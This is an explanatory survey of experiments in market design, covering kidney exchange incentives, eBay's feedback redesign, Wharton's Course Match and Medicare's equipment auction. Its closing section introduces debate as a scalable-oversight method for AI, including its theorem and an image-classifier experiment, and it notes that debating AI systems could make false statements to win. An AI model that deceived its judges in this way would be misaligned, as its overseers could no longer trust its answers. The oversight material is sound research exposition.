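A platform could guarantee each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. In the example, the platform would choose Uma over Sam, and the total would still be three. Ashlagi and Roth showed that this guarantee reduces the number of transplants only slightly in almost every large pool, though the loss is very large in the worst case. Their model covers a single pool at one moment, but patients and donors keep arriving in a real one.

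The American pilot gave bonus weight to matches within one hospital to encourage hospitals to enrol their easy pairs. Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues (2013) tested bigger bonuses by rerunning 15 past matches. Reruns can show how a bonus would change the matches in an existing pool, but not whether hospitals would enrol more of their easy pairs in response.

Agarwal and colleagues propose paying hospitals in points for what their pairs and donors add to the pool. Under the rules they studied, a hospital's reward was the chance that its own patient got a kidney, which could be very different:

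| Enrolled by the hospital | Chance of a match | Transplants added |
|---|---|---|
| Type O altruistic donor | 93% | 1.74 |
| Easy pair, such as a type A patient with a type O donor | 80% | 1.34 |
| Hard pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor | 36% | 0.05 |

A hospital would spend one point whenever one of its patients received a kidney, and the platform would not let the hospital's balance fall below a set limit. Hospitals would earn points only for completed transplants, so they could not earn them by enrolling pairs with no real interest in an exchange. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that better rewards would add 55 to 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond. That is well short of the 240 lost, so they also recommend that insurers subsidise the cost of taking part.

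Nobody has tried this exact scheme. The Registry has experimented with its own rewards, and the National Kidney Registry (2021) ranks hospitals by their contribution to the pool and counts the match offers that resulted. But an offer may not lead to a transplant, and the count does not show what hospitals would have enrolled without the reward. The evidence that membership itself helps is better. Ghanbariamin and Chung (2020) compared hospitals that joined the Registry with similar ones that did not, and found that joining made patients on the waiting list more likely to receive a kidney from a living donor.

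Britain, Canada and the Netherlands require hospitals to use a single national platform. In the United States, a mandate could backfire if it banned internal exchanges but could not force hospitals to enrol their patients. Suppose a platform can match half of a hospital's pairs, the hospital can match 30 percent itself, and it values each transplant at $50,000. Without a mandate, the hospital enrols its pairs only if this costs less than $10,000 per pair, because the platform matches an additional 20 percent of them. With the ban, it enrols them at any cost up to $25,000 per pair, but above that it stops doing exchanges. Costs remain a concern for American hospitals, and *Managing the Costs of Kidney Paired Donation* (Lentine, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how they handle them.

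Platforms can also look for easy-to-match pairs among compatible pairs, in which the patient could take their own donor's kidney but joins an exchange to find a better match. Many of these pairs include a type O donor. The National Kidney Registry (2024) credits them with cutting the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5. In Britain, 286 of the 1,897 pairs that took part between April 2019 and March 2025 were compatible.

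European countries have begun to pool their patients and face similar difficulties, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Kidney Exchange*. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) studies how participants might manipulate such programmes. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) considers whether altruistic donors can help produce exchanges that no group would want to leave, a condition related to stability in the doctors' match. If the American estimates of scale apply in Europe, small countries have the most to gain from a shared pool. But each country could still match its easy pairs at home and enter only the hard ones in the pool.

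## eBay seller ratings and course places at Wharton

Kidney exchanges lose transplants when hospitals withhold their easiest-to-match pairs. Similarly, many buyers on the online marketplace eBay withheld complaints. The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School needed to know how much each of about 1,700 students wanted each of up to 350 courses, but it was unclear whether students could put that into numbers. Theory usually assumes that people can and will report the information a mechanism requires. Economists tested that assumption in the laboratory for eBay and Wharton, which were both planning new ways to collect people's judgements.

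### Why eBay's feedback was almost all positive

An eBay buyer pays a stranger before receiving the goods, so the buyer takes most of the risk. To help buyers decide whom to trust, eBay let both sides rate each trade as positive, neutral or negative, and published every rating immediately. A trader's score was the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied 700,000 trades from 2006 and 2007. They advised eBay on its redesign under an agreement that let them publish its data. In a related sample of users, 67 percent had a perfect record. Buyers were probably less happy than that suggests, since Dellarocas and Wood had estimated, with some assumptions about why people don't leave feedback, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of trades.

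Fear of retaliation probably explains the silence. A seller who received a negative rating could see it and answer with another. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had gone second more than 85 percent of the time, and sellers who answered one negative rating with another typically did so within a day. Negative ratings hurt buyers because many of them also sold things on eBay. Retaliating also gave sellers something to bargain with, since eBay would remove ratings if both sides agreed. Mutual complaints made up less than 1.2 percent of the trades in which both sides left feedback, but the threat kept many buyers quiet.

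Answering one rating with another also did some good, because sellers often promised a positive rating in return for one, which encouraged buyers to record trades that had gone well. About 70 percent of buyers and 70 percent of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left it in 49 percent of trades, but both did in 64 percent. A redesign that stopped retaliation might therefore also have discouraged many honest positive ratings.

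### Three feedback rules in the laboratory

One proposal was to make ratings blind, so that neither buyer nor seller saw the other's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed. The other proposal kept the old ratings but added a detailed rating that only buyers could give and that sellers could not trace to a particular buyer.

Two other websites that used blind ratings provided some evidence of their effects. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, buyers were unhappy in 18.7 percent of their ratings, compared with 1.4 percent on the American site, but the difference could also reflect worse postal services in Brazil. RentACoder, where companies hire programmers, switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests less retaliation, but programmers also received fewer ratings. Neither comparison showed whether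 buyers received better goods.

Bolton and colleagues therefore built a small market in Cologne with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, the computer put participants into groups of one seller and three buyers. A perfect item was worth between 100 and 300 points to each buyer. The highest bidder won the item and paid roughly the second-highest bid. The seller received the money and then chose the item's quality, *q*, from 0 to 1. If the price was *p* and a perfect item was worth *v* to the winner, the seller earned *p* − 100*q* and the winner earned *qv* − *p*.

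Suppose *v* is 200 and *p* is 150. If the seller delivers a perfect item, both earn 50. If the seller delivers nothing, the seller earns 150 and the buyer loses 150. The seller always earns more within a round by cutting quality, so a selfish seller delivers good items only to attract higher bids later. The last round has no later bids to attract, so buyers who expect selfishness won't bid. A good reputation is then worthless in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out trade in every earlier round. Real participants did trade, so ratings could still make a difference.

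The experiment ran two sessions under each feedback rule. Under the open rule, which imitated eBay's, a participant who had not yet rated could see the other side's rating and respond. Under the blind rule, both sides rated at the same time. The one-sided rule kept the open system and also let the buyer give a rating from 1 to 5, which the seller could not see before responding.

| | Open | Blind | One-sided rating added |
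|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left feedback | about 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left feedback | about 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gain in total value over the open rule | – | 16% | 27% |

Under every rule, buyers praised perfect items and condemned terrible ones, but under the two new rules they rated items of 40 to 99 percent quality more harshly. Scores then predicted sellers' behaviour better, and sellers had more reason to deliver. After adjustment for price and round, quality was about 20 percentage points higher under the one-sided rule and about 9 points higher under the blind rule. The blind rule's 9-point difference could easily have been chance, as could the 16 percent gain in value. The experiment therefore supports both rules for making ratings more accurate, but only the one-sided rule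 for improving the goods.

### A launch in stages

eBay chose the one-sided rating. In early March 2007 it started a pilot in Australia, Belgium, France, India, Ireland, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, and in the first week of May it launched the system worldwide. Bolton and colleagues write that their analysis guided eBay's decision, but the laboratory sessions they report took place in April. Those sessions could have influenced the worldwide launch, but not the choice of what to pilot.

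Buyers could now give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, the seller's communication, the speed of delivery and the shipping charges. eBay showed only the averages, and only once a seller had ten ratings, so that sellers could not tell who had marked them down.

The old ratings hardly changed in the first ten weeks, but buyers used the new ones differently. Among 27,759 sellers in five of the pilot countries, most still had a perfect record under the old system, while very few averaged a perfect 5 under the new one. About 15 percent of the buyers who gave a seller the lowest detailed rating still left a positive public one. Sellers retaliated against 0.4 percent of these buyers, but against 46.8 percent of those who gave the lowest detailed rating and also complained publicly. A positive rating can therefore reflect something other than satisfaction, which also matters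 to AI companies that train on users' approval.

The effect on trade is less well documented. Bolton and colleagues report that sellers with relatively good detailed ratings became more likely to sell what they listed, and sellers with poor ones less likely, but they withheld the figures at eBay's request. The pilot also lasted only two months. If buyers had stopped leaving feedback, eBay could have noticed in that time, while the damage was confined to the pilot countries. But sellers might take much longer to find ways around a new system.

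The experiment left out dishonest buyers, because the computer transferred every payment automatically. On eBay, some sellers complained that buyers threatened them with bad ratings, and a rating that sellers couldn't answer could make such threats more effective. Every participant in the experiment sold in some rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Many eBay buyers never sold anything and had less to fear from retaliation, so the experiment may have overstated the benefit of removing retaliation. It may also have overstated how well the blind rule would work, since a dishonest seller on eBay could have delayed rating the buyer, kept the buyer's complaint hidden until the deadline, and cheated others in the meantime.

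In spring 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving neutral or negative ratings. Sellers could still reward a buyer with a positive rating.

### Buying courses with points

eBay's buyers knew when they had received bad goods, and the difficulty was getting them to admit it. Wharton's students had plenty of reason to tell a computer which courses they wanted, but they might not be able to do it accurately.

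Wharton had been auctioning course places for artificial money. Students divided a budget of points among the courses they wanted. If a course had 40 seats, the 40 highest bidders got them and each paid the 41st-highest bid. Students could then buy and sell seats in eight more rounds, but the first round mostly settled who got the popular courses.

This resembles the second-price auction described earlier, but it lacks that auction's incentive for honesty. A firm that loses a spectrum auction can spend its money on something else, whereas points are worthless after graduation. Suppose a student with 5,000 points bids 3,000 for a negotiation course and 2,000 for a finance course. A bid of 3,200 would have won the negotiation course, and 500 would have won the finance course. She gets only the finance course and has about 4,500 points left, although she had enough for both. To bid well, she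 would have had to guess what everyone else would bid.

The economist Eric Budish had proposed an alternative in 2011, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Students tell a computer how much they want each course, and they all receive nearly equal budgets. The computer then looks for prices that fill the popular courses without overfilling them when it buys every student the best schedule they can afford.

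Suppose Leah has 5,001 points and Max has 5,000. Both need two courses. Negotiation and venture capital have one seat each, and the other courses are free because they never fill up. Both students would like both popular courses, but prefer negotiation if they can have only one. The computer sets the price of negotiation at 5,001 and venture capital at 4,000. Leah gets negotiation and a free course. Max can't afford negotiation, so he gets venture capital and a free course. He may envy Leah, but only because of one course. If their budgets were equal, no price would work, because either both could afford negotiation or neither could. The small random differences in budgets break such ties. At Wharton these differences were at most 1.6 percent of a second-year student's budget.

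In a large school, one student has little influence on prices. At given prices, a false report can only make the computer buy a schedule the student likes less. Honesty is therefore approximately the best policy, though an honest report may still be hard to produce.

### A test with real preferences

Wharton students could choose from hundreds of millions of possible schedules, too many for anyone to rank. They instead gave each course a value of up to 100 and could add adjustments for pairs of courses. A student who wanted either of two accounting courses, but not both, could enter a negative adjustment for taking them together. The computer added up these numbers to rank every schedule.

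Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested this with 132 Wharton MBA students in eight sessions in late 2011. They asked students to use their own preferences for 25 real courses from the coming semester. Assigning preferences, as the researchers did in the experiment with medical students described earlier, would have been little use here, because participants would only have typed the assigned numbers back into the computer.

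Each student used both the old auction and the new method to choose a schedule, with ten minutes to enter values for the new method. The students then saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which schedule in each pair they preferred. Budish and Kessler treated these choices as the students' true preferences, reasonably assuming that people can compare two schedules more easily than they can score 25 courses.

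Students were asked twice which schedule they preferred. Both times, 56 chose the one from the new method and 42 chose the one from the auction. Another 17 changed their minds, and 17 had received the same schedule from both. The new method had more supporters in six of the eight sessions and tied in the other two. Students also envied one another's schedules less under the new method, but the gains were modest. According to the values students had entered, 79 should have preferred the new method's schedule and 35 the auction's, so mistakes in reporting those values had apparently removed much of the benefit.

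Students' choices contradicted their stated values in 15.6 percent of the comparisons, and in 7.9 percent of those where they felt strongly. Most contradictions were small. Students were better at ranking courses than at saying how much more they wanted one than another. A student's ranking is enough to show that a schedule with their first, third and fifth choices is better than one with their second, fourth and sixth. But comparing the first, fifth and sixth with the second, third and fourth requires the exact values the student gave each course. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons of the second kind.

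Some contradictions arose because students could not enter all of their preferences. Many liked a balanced schedule, with at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, but the system only accepted values for courses and pairs of courses. In 15 of the roughly 260 contradictions, a student chose a balanced schedule over an unbalanced one that the computer had ranked higher. Students probably had other preferences that they could not enter and that nobody thought to look for. Wharton's committee considered a richer language for entering preferences but decided that it would be too complicated.

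No student's real schedule depended on the experiment, so some may not have tried very hard, but careless answers would mostly have hidden a difference between the systems rather than created one. A student who disliked the old auction could have used it badly on purpose, but the participants' opinion of it was almost identical to the school average. Budish invented the new method, so he also had an interest in the outcome, and he later acquired a stake in Cognomos, the company Wharton created in 2017 to take over the system.

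### From 25 courses to 351

The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the method, which it named Course Match and first used in autumn 2013. Budish and Kessler had also surveyed the participants for problems that the theory had missed, and found that many considered the new method a black box. The test version had shown students their schedules but not the prices, so they couldn't see why they had missed a course. Wharton therefore displayed the prices in the real system. It kept the language the same, but trained students to use the numbers and let them see more of their highest-ranked schedules so that they could spot mistakes.

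A laboratory session with 25 courses could not show whether a computer could assign course places for a whole school. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how the system handled 351 courses in spring 2014. Seven servers ran for 48 hours and solved about 4.5 billion small optimisation problems, but the best prices they found could still leave some courses with more students than seats. The designers tried penalising overfull courses more heavily during the search, but to their surprise this produced more of them. So they added a step that raised the prices of overfull courses until everyone fitted. This left empty seats in some popular courses, so the computer then gave students 10 percent more points to spend on seats still available.

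Budish and Kessler report these changes after the launch:

| | Last year of the auction | First year of Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the system fair | 28% | 65% |
| Students who rated it effective | 24% | 53% |
| Students with none of the 20 most popular courses (autumn) | 32% | 13% |
| Students with three or more of them (autumn) | 5% | 0% |

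The figures for popular courses are especially useful because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the new system. Still, the comparison is between two different years, and Wharton had put a lot of effort into explaining the change. A stricter comparison would have required asking students for their true preferences while they were still bidding in the old auction, which Wharton refused to do because it thought this would confuse them.

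Students kept making mistakes, which Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) call the system's one major shortcoming in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*. They propose having software present each student with a few pairs of schedules to choose between, much as Budish and Kessler did in their test. In simulations, ten such choices raised the average student's satisfaction by 7 to 11 percent and the worst-off student's by 17 to 29 percent.

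### A profitable lie found by computer

The 2011 test did not examine whether students could gain by lying, because Budish and Kessler had told them to report honestly. Checking this by computer meant recalculating the whole allocation for every possible lie, which took far too long. Budish's early checks covered only two students and four courses.

*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much faster algorithm and used it to search real data from three schools for lies that would benefit a student. The search program started from a student's reported values, changed them one course at a time and kept any change that helped. It found few or no reliable gains at two of the schools. At the third, it found a simple trick that worked against the first version of the new algorithm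 and that the researchers had failed to predict in more than a year of work.

The algorithm made small changes to students' budgets so that every course with a price filled exactly. These changes depended on what students reported, which could have given them a reason to lie. As a safeguard, the algorithm could not leave a student envying anyone who had started with a smaller budget. But this rule meant that a student could sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Leah starts with a larger budget than Max, and values statistics at 60, negotiation at 50 and marketing at 30. Statistics is free because it never fills up. The algorithm is about to give Leah statistics and marketing, worth 90 to her, and to give Max negotiation and a course she doesn't want. She doesn't envy him, so the plan is allowed. But if she claims that statistics is worth only 5 to her, her schedule appears to be worth 35 and Max's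 50, so the algorithm must find another plan. The new plan may give her negotiation. She can still have statistics because it is free, so her schedule would really be worth 110.

The fix was to include the free courses when checking for envy. Leah values Max's schedule plus statistics at 110, so the algorithm rejects the original plan even if she is honest, and she has no reason to lie. After this change, the program found far fewer profitable lies, and a variant of the algorithm went into use. The program searched only for simple lies, and students may think of more complicated ones. But it also had more information about the other students' preferences than any real student would.

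## Medicare's auction for medical equipment

Wharton tried its new system on students before the whole school depended on it. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older and disabled people, also ran pilots before it began buying medical equipment by auction. But it then changed the pricing rule and launched the new version over the objections of 167 auction experts.

Medicare pays for medical equipment used at home, such as wheelchairs, hospital beds and oxygen concentrators. About a quarter of Medicare patients use such equipment in a given year, as Ji reports in *Can Competitive Bidding Work in Health Care?* (2021). Medicare had long paid suppliers fixed prices based largely on list prices from the late 1980s, and often paid more than private insurers did. A 1997 law required Medicare to try competitive bidding. Between 1999 and 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services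 (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, held pilots in Polk County, Florida, and San Antonio, Texas. The pilots saved money, and in 2003 Congress authorised a larger programme, starting with the biggest cities.

### Bids that suppliers could abandon

In each city, suppliers bid separately for each category of equipment. A supplier named a price for every item in the category, and CMS combined these prices into a weighted average. CMS then accepted suppliers in order, starting with the lowest average, until their combined capacity met expected demand.

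Two other rules were unusual. CMS set the price of each item at the median of the winning bids, so it offered about half the winners less than they had asked for. In Boston, for example, CMS offered 23 suppliers contracts for oxygen equipment at the 12th-lowest bid. Winners could also refuse the contract without penalty after seeing the price.

Suppose CMS wants three wheelchairs, and five suppliers can each provide one. The cost is 50 for A, 60 for B and C, and 80 for D. E is waiting for a quote from the manufacturer, and its cost is equally likely to be 30 or 150, an average of 90. If E bids 90 and the others bid their costs, A, B and C win. The median of their bids is 60, all three accept that price, and E earns nothing.

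Now suppose E bids 10. The winners are E, A and either B or C, and the median falls to 50. If E's cost turns out to be 30, it supplies a wheelchair and gains 20. If the cost is 150, it refuses the contract and loses nothing. E therefore gains 10 on average by bidding far below its cost. CMS ends up with one or two wheelchairs instead of three, because B, C and D won't supply one for 50.

A standard auction pays winners the lowest losing bid and holds them to their offers. With the original bids, A, B and C would each receive D's 80. If E bid 10, the price would be C's or B's 60, and E would have to supply a wheelchair whatever it cost. It would gain 30 or lose 90, an average loss of 30. Here is what E gains on average by bidding 10 under each combination of rules:

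| Price paid to winners | Winners may refuse | Winners must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Median winning bid | +10 | −40 |
| Lowest losing bid | +15 | −30 |

Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman show in *Designed to Fail* that a supplier that already knows its cost can't gain or lose by bidding low. If the price is above its cost, an honest bid would have won too, and if the price is below its cost, it can refuse to supply. Real suppliers had further reasons to bid low. They could put off working out their costs, and they could see all the prices before choosing which categories to supply. With many winners, one low bid would also hardly change the median.

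The median rule can cause a shortage even when all bidders bid their true cost. If C's cost were 70, the median of the three winning bids would still be 60, and C would refuse to supply at that price.

CMS knew that low bids might be a problem, and in 2007 it adopted minimum bids to keep out offers it called "irrational, infeasible". But a very low bid was rational under these rules, and a minimum can't stop a supplier from making a believable bid that it may not honour.

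### The launch and the letters

CMS first held the larger auction in nine cities in 2008. Congress cancelled it after complaints about unfair qualification procedures and prices too low to last, according to Cramton and Katzman. Medicare instead cut its fixed equipment prices by 9.5 percent everywhere. CMS then made changes that Cramton and Katzman considered minor and took new bids in November 2009.

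On 26 September 2010, before the new prices took effect, the auction experts wrote to Pete Stark, chair of the health subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee. Roth, Milgrom, Wilson, Plott and Budish, who between them had worked on the doctors' match, the spectrum auctions and Course Match, were among the signers. The *Letter from 167 Concerned Auction Experts on Medicare Competitive Bidding Program* (2010) objected to both unusual rules and to two other features.

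One problem was the weighted average of each supplier's bids, which used CMS's estimates of demand as weights. If a supplier thought CMS had overestimated demand for walkers and underestimated demand for walker accessories, it could bid low on walkers and high on accessories without changing its average. Prices would then diverge from costs, and suppliers might neglect orders for the underpriced items. The other problem was secrecy. Ten months after the bidding, the public still did not know who had won contracts.

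The new prices took effect in nine metropolitan areas on 1 January 2011. That June, a second letter, with 244 signatures, asked President Obama to intervene and complained about CMS's "disregard" of expert recommendations (*Cramton appeals to Obama on Medicare auction design*, 2011). HomeCare (2011), a magazine for equipment suppliers, printed the letter along with a call for grassroots lobbying. CMS could easily have thought the economists and suppliers were running a single campaign, even though the economists wanted a better auction and many suppliers wanted higher prices.

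In April 2012, according to Caltech, a government report said that the auction had saved taxpayers $202.1 million in 2011 without harming patients' health. It predicted that taxpayers and patients together would save $42.8 billion over ten years. But Peter Cramton, who had organised the letters, found in the early data that suppliers were dropping out and claims for equipment were falling, and he blamed this for more emergency visits and hospital stays. On 1 July 2013 CMS extended the programme to 91 more areas despite opposition. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Full Steam Ahead!*, which supported the expansion, called that opposition fierce.

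### A simple version in the laboratory

By then CMS also had experimental evidence against its rules. Plott had set the auction as a problem for his class at Caltech, and two undergraduates spent a year on it. They ran their sessions in October and November 2010, too late to affect the bids but before the prices took effect. *The CMS Auction* (Merlob, Plott and Zhang, 2011), a working paper, reported the results in April of that year, and a leading economics journal published Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2012). A grant to Cramton helped pay for some of the sessions.

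In each auction, a buyer playing the government wanted seven units, and 12 or 16 students each had one to sell. The computer drew each seller's cost at random between 100 and 1,000, and bids could range from 50 to 1,050. The experimenters began with the standard auction and changed the rules one at a time. The results below are for 12 sellers. The competitive price is the eighth-lowest cost, because that is the cost of the cheapest seller whose unit the government doesn't need.

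| Price paid to winners | May winners refuse? | Units bought, out of 7 | Price as a share of the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest losing bid | No | 7.0 | 104% |
| Lowest losing bid | Yes | 5.8 | 84% |
| Median winning bid | No | 7.0 | 89% |
| Median winning bid, first run | Yes | 4.2 | 70% |
| Median winning bid, second run | Yes | 2.2 | 35% |

Medicare's version performed worse as bidders gained experience. The share of bids at the minimum rose from 12 percent in the first run to 26 percent in the second. With 16 sellers, the government bought only 1.7 units on average. In 138 auctions under Medicare's two rules, it bought all seven units only three times and bought nothing about a fifth of the time.

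Making bids binding while keeping the median price might not work with real suppliers, because they could stay away. The government got all seven units under this rule in the table, but the students had to take part and had to sell even at a loss. Those with high costs often bid the maximum to avoid winning.

Merlob and colleagues also tested whether students were bidding low out of spite, to ruin the price for everyone else. When they charged a fee to bid, the very low bids disappeared, which suggests that students had made them because they were free. However, many sellers with high costs also stopped bidding, and under Medicare's rules the government still bought fewer than four units.

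No complete theory of this auction existed, so nobody could calculate from the laboratory results what would happen in a real city. Merlob and colleagues argued that failure in a simple case is still "a realistic warning" about complex ones, and that anyone who disagreed should explain why the same behaviour would not appear in the field. That burden of proof seems fair. An auction that works with one product may still fail with two hundred, but it's hard to see why adding products would make suppliers less interested in a contract they can refuse without penalty.

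The argument is a weaker guide to how severe the failure will be, because a real market can have features that limit the damage. CMS rejected bids it judged impossibly low, and it could approach other suppliers when winners refused contracts. A real supplier that turned down a contract gave up Medicare's business in that category and city for three years, whereas a student could bid again a few minutes later.

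### Prices, supply and patients

Ji used Medicare's records from 2009 to 2015 to compare changes in cities that joined the programme with changes in cities that kept fixed prices. Prices of the covered items fell by 45 percent, and the share of patients using them fell by about 11 percent. Use fell most for walkers, at 23 percent, and least for oxygen equipment, at 5 percent. Prices therefore fell too far and supply suffered, as the laboratory experiments had suggested, but the drop in use was much smaller than the 40 to 75 percent shortfall under the government's auction in the laboratory.

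Ji found little sign that the fall in use came from patients giving up equipment they hardly needed, which would have done little harm. New users went without about as often as people who already had the same kind of equipment and might have wanted a replacement. The patients who went without were no healthier than the others, and they were more likely to be poor. Patients leaving hospital were 7.8 percent less likely to receive equipment within a week, but only 4.2 percent less likely within a month, so some evidently waited longer for it.

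To find out how much the auction rules were to blame, Ji obtained the suppliers' bids through a freedom of information request and used them to estimate costs. Prices were on average 6 percent below the level at which supply would have met demand. A standard auction could have cut the old fixed prices by about 43 percent without causing a shortage, so Medicare's unusual rules saved very little extra money. These estimates assume that suppliers with higher costs bid higher, but in the laboratory many of the students with the highest costs made the lowest bids. The 6 percent figure is therefore less certain than the measured changes in price and use.

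*Getting the Price Right?* (Ding, Duggan and Starc, 2025) is more favourable to the programme. It found that the price of breathing devices for sleep apnoea fell by 44.8 percent and the quantity by only 4.3 percent. The reduction in quantity was concentrated among patients for whom the device was less clinically appropriate. But sleep apnoea devices may be unusual. NBER's *The Impact of Competitive Bidding in the Medicare Program* (2021) reports that the same research found a 9.3 percent fall in quantity across 12 kinds of equipment, which is close to Ji's figure.

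CMS has monitored patients' health since 2011. Its *Health Status Monitoring Summary of Findings thru the Fourth Quarter of 2023* reports "no negative changes" from the programme. The agency is judging its own work, but its measures, such as hospital stays and emergency visits, are relevant, and the results make Cramton's early warning about patients' health look too strong. The measures are also fairly blunt, so they can miss the harm to an old man who waits three weeks for a walker but never falls.

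Other harms may take longer to appear. *The Long-Run Impacts of Regulated Price Cuts* examined types of medical device whose Medicare prices fell by 61 percent over ten years. Manufacturers introduced 25 percent fewer new products and filed 75 percent fewer patents, and the lost innovation may have cancelled out the savings. A better auction might not have prevented this, because Ji estimates that it would have cut prices almost as much.

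### Why the pilots did not expose the flaw

In the Florida and Texas pilots, CMS had paid winners an average of the winning bids, adjusted upwards. It switched to the median only after the pilots ended. An upward adjustment can leave the price high enough for the more expensive winners to accept, whereas paying the median guarantees that some of them get less than they bid. The pilots could show that bidding lowered prices, but not whether suppliers would accept contracts at the median. Guala and Alexandrova's account of the spectrum auctions implies that the new rule needed its own test.

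Medicare's high existing prices also made the flaw hard to see. Almost any auction would have produced large savings, so officials looking mainly at savings would have had little reason to suspect the rules. Cramton and Katzman argue that the pilots had serious problems and that CMS made small adjustments when it should have started again.

A new laboratory test would have been quick and cheap by comparison. Each Caltech session lasted an hour and a half. Cramton and Katzman (2011) report that developing an alternative auction, testing it, and demonstrating it to suppliers and officials took less than a month in the spring of 2011.

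### How the rules changed

In 2015, Congress addressed the problem of bidders refusing contracts without penalty by requiring every bidder to post a bond, which it could forfeit if it bid low and then refused the contract. CMS set the bond at $50,000 for each area. In the wheelchair example, any penalty above 20 for refusing would make E's low bid unprofitable, because E would have to pay the penalty half the time.

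The existing contracts expired at the end of 2018, and CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A* describes a gap in the programme through 2019 and 2020. For the next round, which began in 2021, CMS set the price at the highest winning bid instead of the median, so that no winner would receive less than it had asked for. It took bids on 15 categories but awarded contracts for only two, back braces and knee braces. CMS said the other bids would not have produced the expected savings. Earlier rounds had already pushed prices down, perhaps further than suppliers could sustain, so there may have been little left to save. The highest winning bidder also had a reason to bid above its cost, since its own bid could set the price. The brace contracts ended in December 2023, and the programme has been paused since.

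The economists' contribution to these changes is unclear. Both addressed objections in their 2010 letter, but they came at least five years later, and suppliers had been lobbying Congress throughout. Congress probably passed the law on bonds more because of that pressure than because of the experiment.

CMS has since moved partway back towards the old price. It will now pay the 75th percentile of the winning bids, according to its *Durable Medical Equipment, Prosthetics, Orthotics, and Supplies Competitive Bidding Program* (2025). With 23 winners, as in Boston, about five would be offered less than they bid, compared with 11 under the median rule. Merlob and colleagues did not test this price, or a penalty only for winners who refuse.

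The next round will cover products such as glucose monitors, insulin pumps, braces and ostomy supplies. Suppliers will compete to serve the whole country, and CMS expects to choose only about four to ten for most categories. A $50,000 bond would have been large for the average supplier in 2009, which received about $114,000 a year from Medicare, but it is small for a company seeking a national contract. In 2026 CMS proposed doubling the bond for nationwide competitions to deter "disingenuous bids".

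Registration runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 February 2027 (Wolfson, *CMS Posts Competitive Bidding Registration Tools*, 2026), and CMS plans to have contracts in force by January 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in October would exempt ostomy and urological supplies from the auction until the end of 2032. It would also require a technical review and a demonstration project on patients' access to supplies (EconoTimes, *WOCN Backs Bill for Five-Year Medicare Supply Bidding Exemption*, 2026).

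## Debate and other proposals for overseeing stronger AI systems

People who oversee an advanced AI system may have to judge work they cannot check, whereas Medicare's officials could have found out what it costs to supply a wheelchair. Methods by which weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems are called scalable oversight. Debate is one of the most studied of these methods. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems about it, tested it with people, and trained AI models with it.

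### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most useful true information, and the winner gains what the loser loses. Training repeats this many times and reinforces whatever wins. Users of the finished system can ask for an answer without running a debate.

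"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because each side makes only the reply it thinks most likely to win. A debate can therefore stay short even when a full list of pros and cons would be far too long for the judge to read.

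Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left the question of where this is true to experiments. They did prove how much a limited judge could decide if both debaters played as well as possible.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a computer program that has time only for quick calculations. Such a program can answer easy questions alone. If an AI system shows it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. With two systems debating over enough rounds, it can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (Moderate means that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

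Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must then say how many are in each half, and her two figures must add up to seven. She says four from 1 to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob challenges the second figure, so Alice has to split that range as well. After four splits she is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

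*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge needs to read. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation of about a million elementary steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge needs 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the error if there is one.

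The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them in support of rival answers. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Random pixels are easy to beat, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* later added a comparison with a single adviser choosing the pixels. Debaters in this setup can also show the judge only real pixels, whereas debaters who argue in words can make false statements.

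### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

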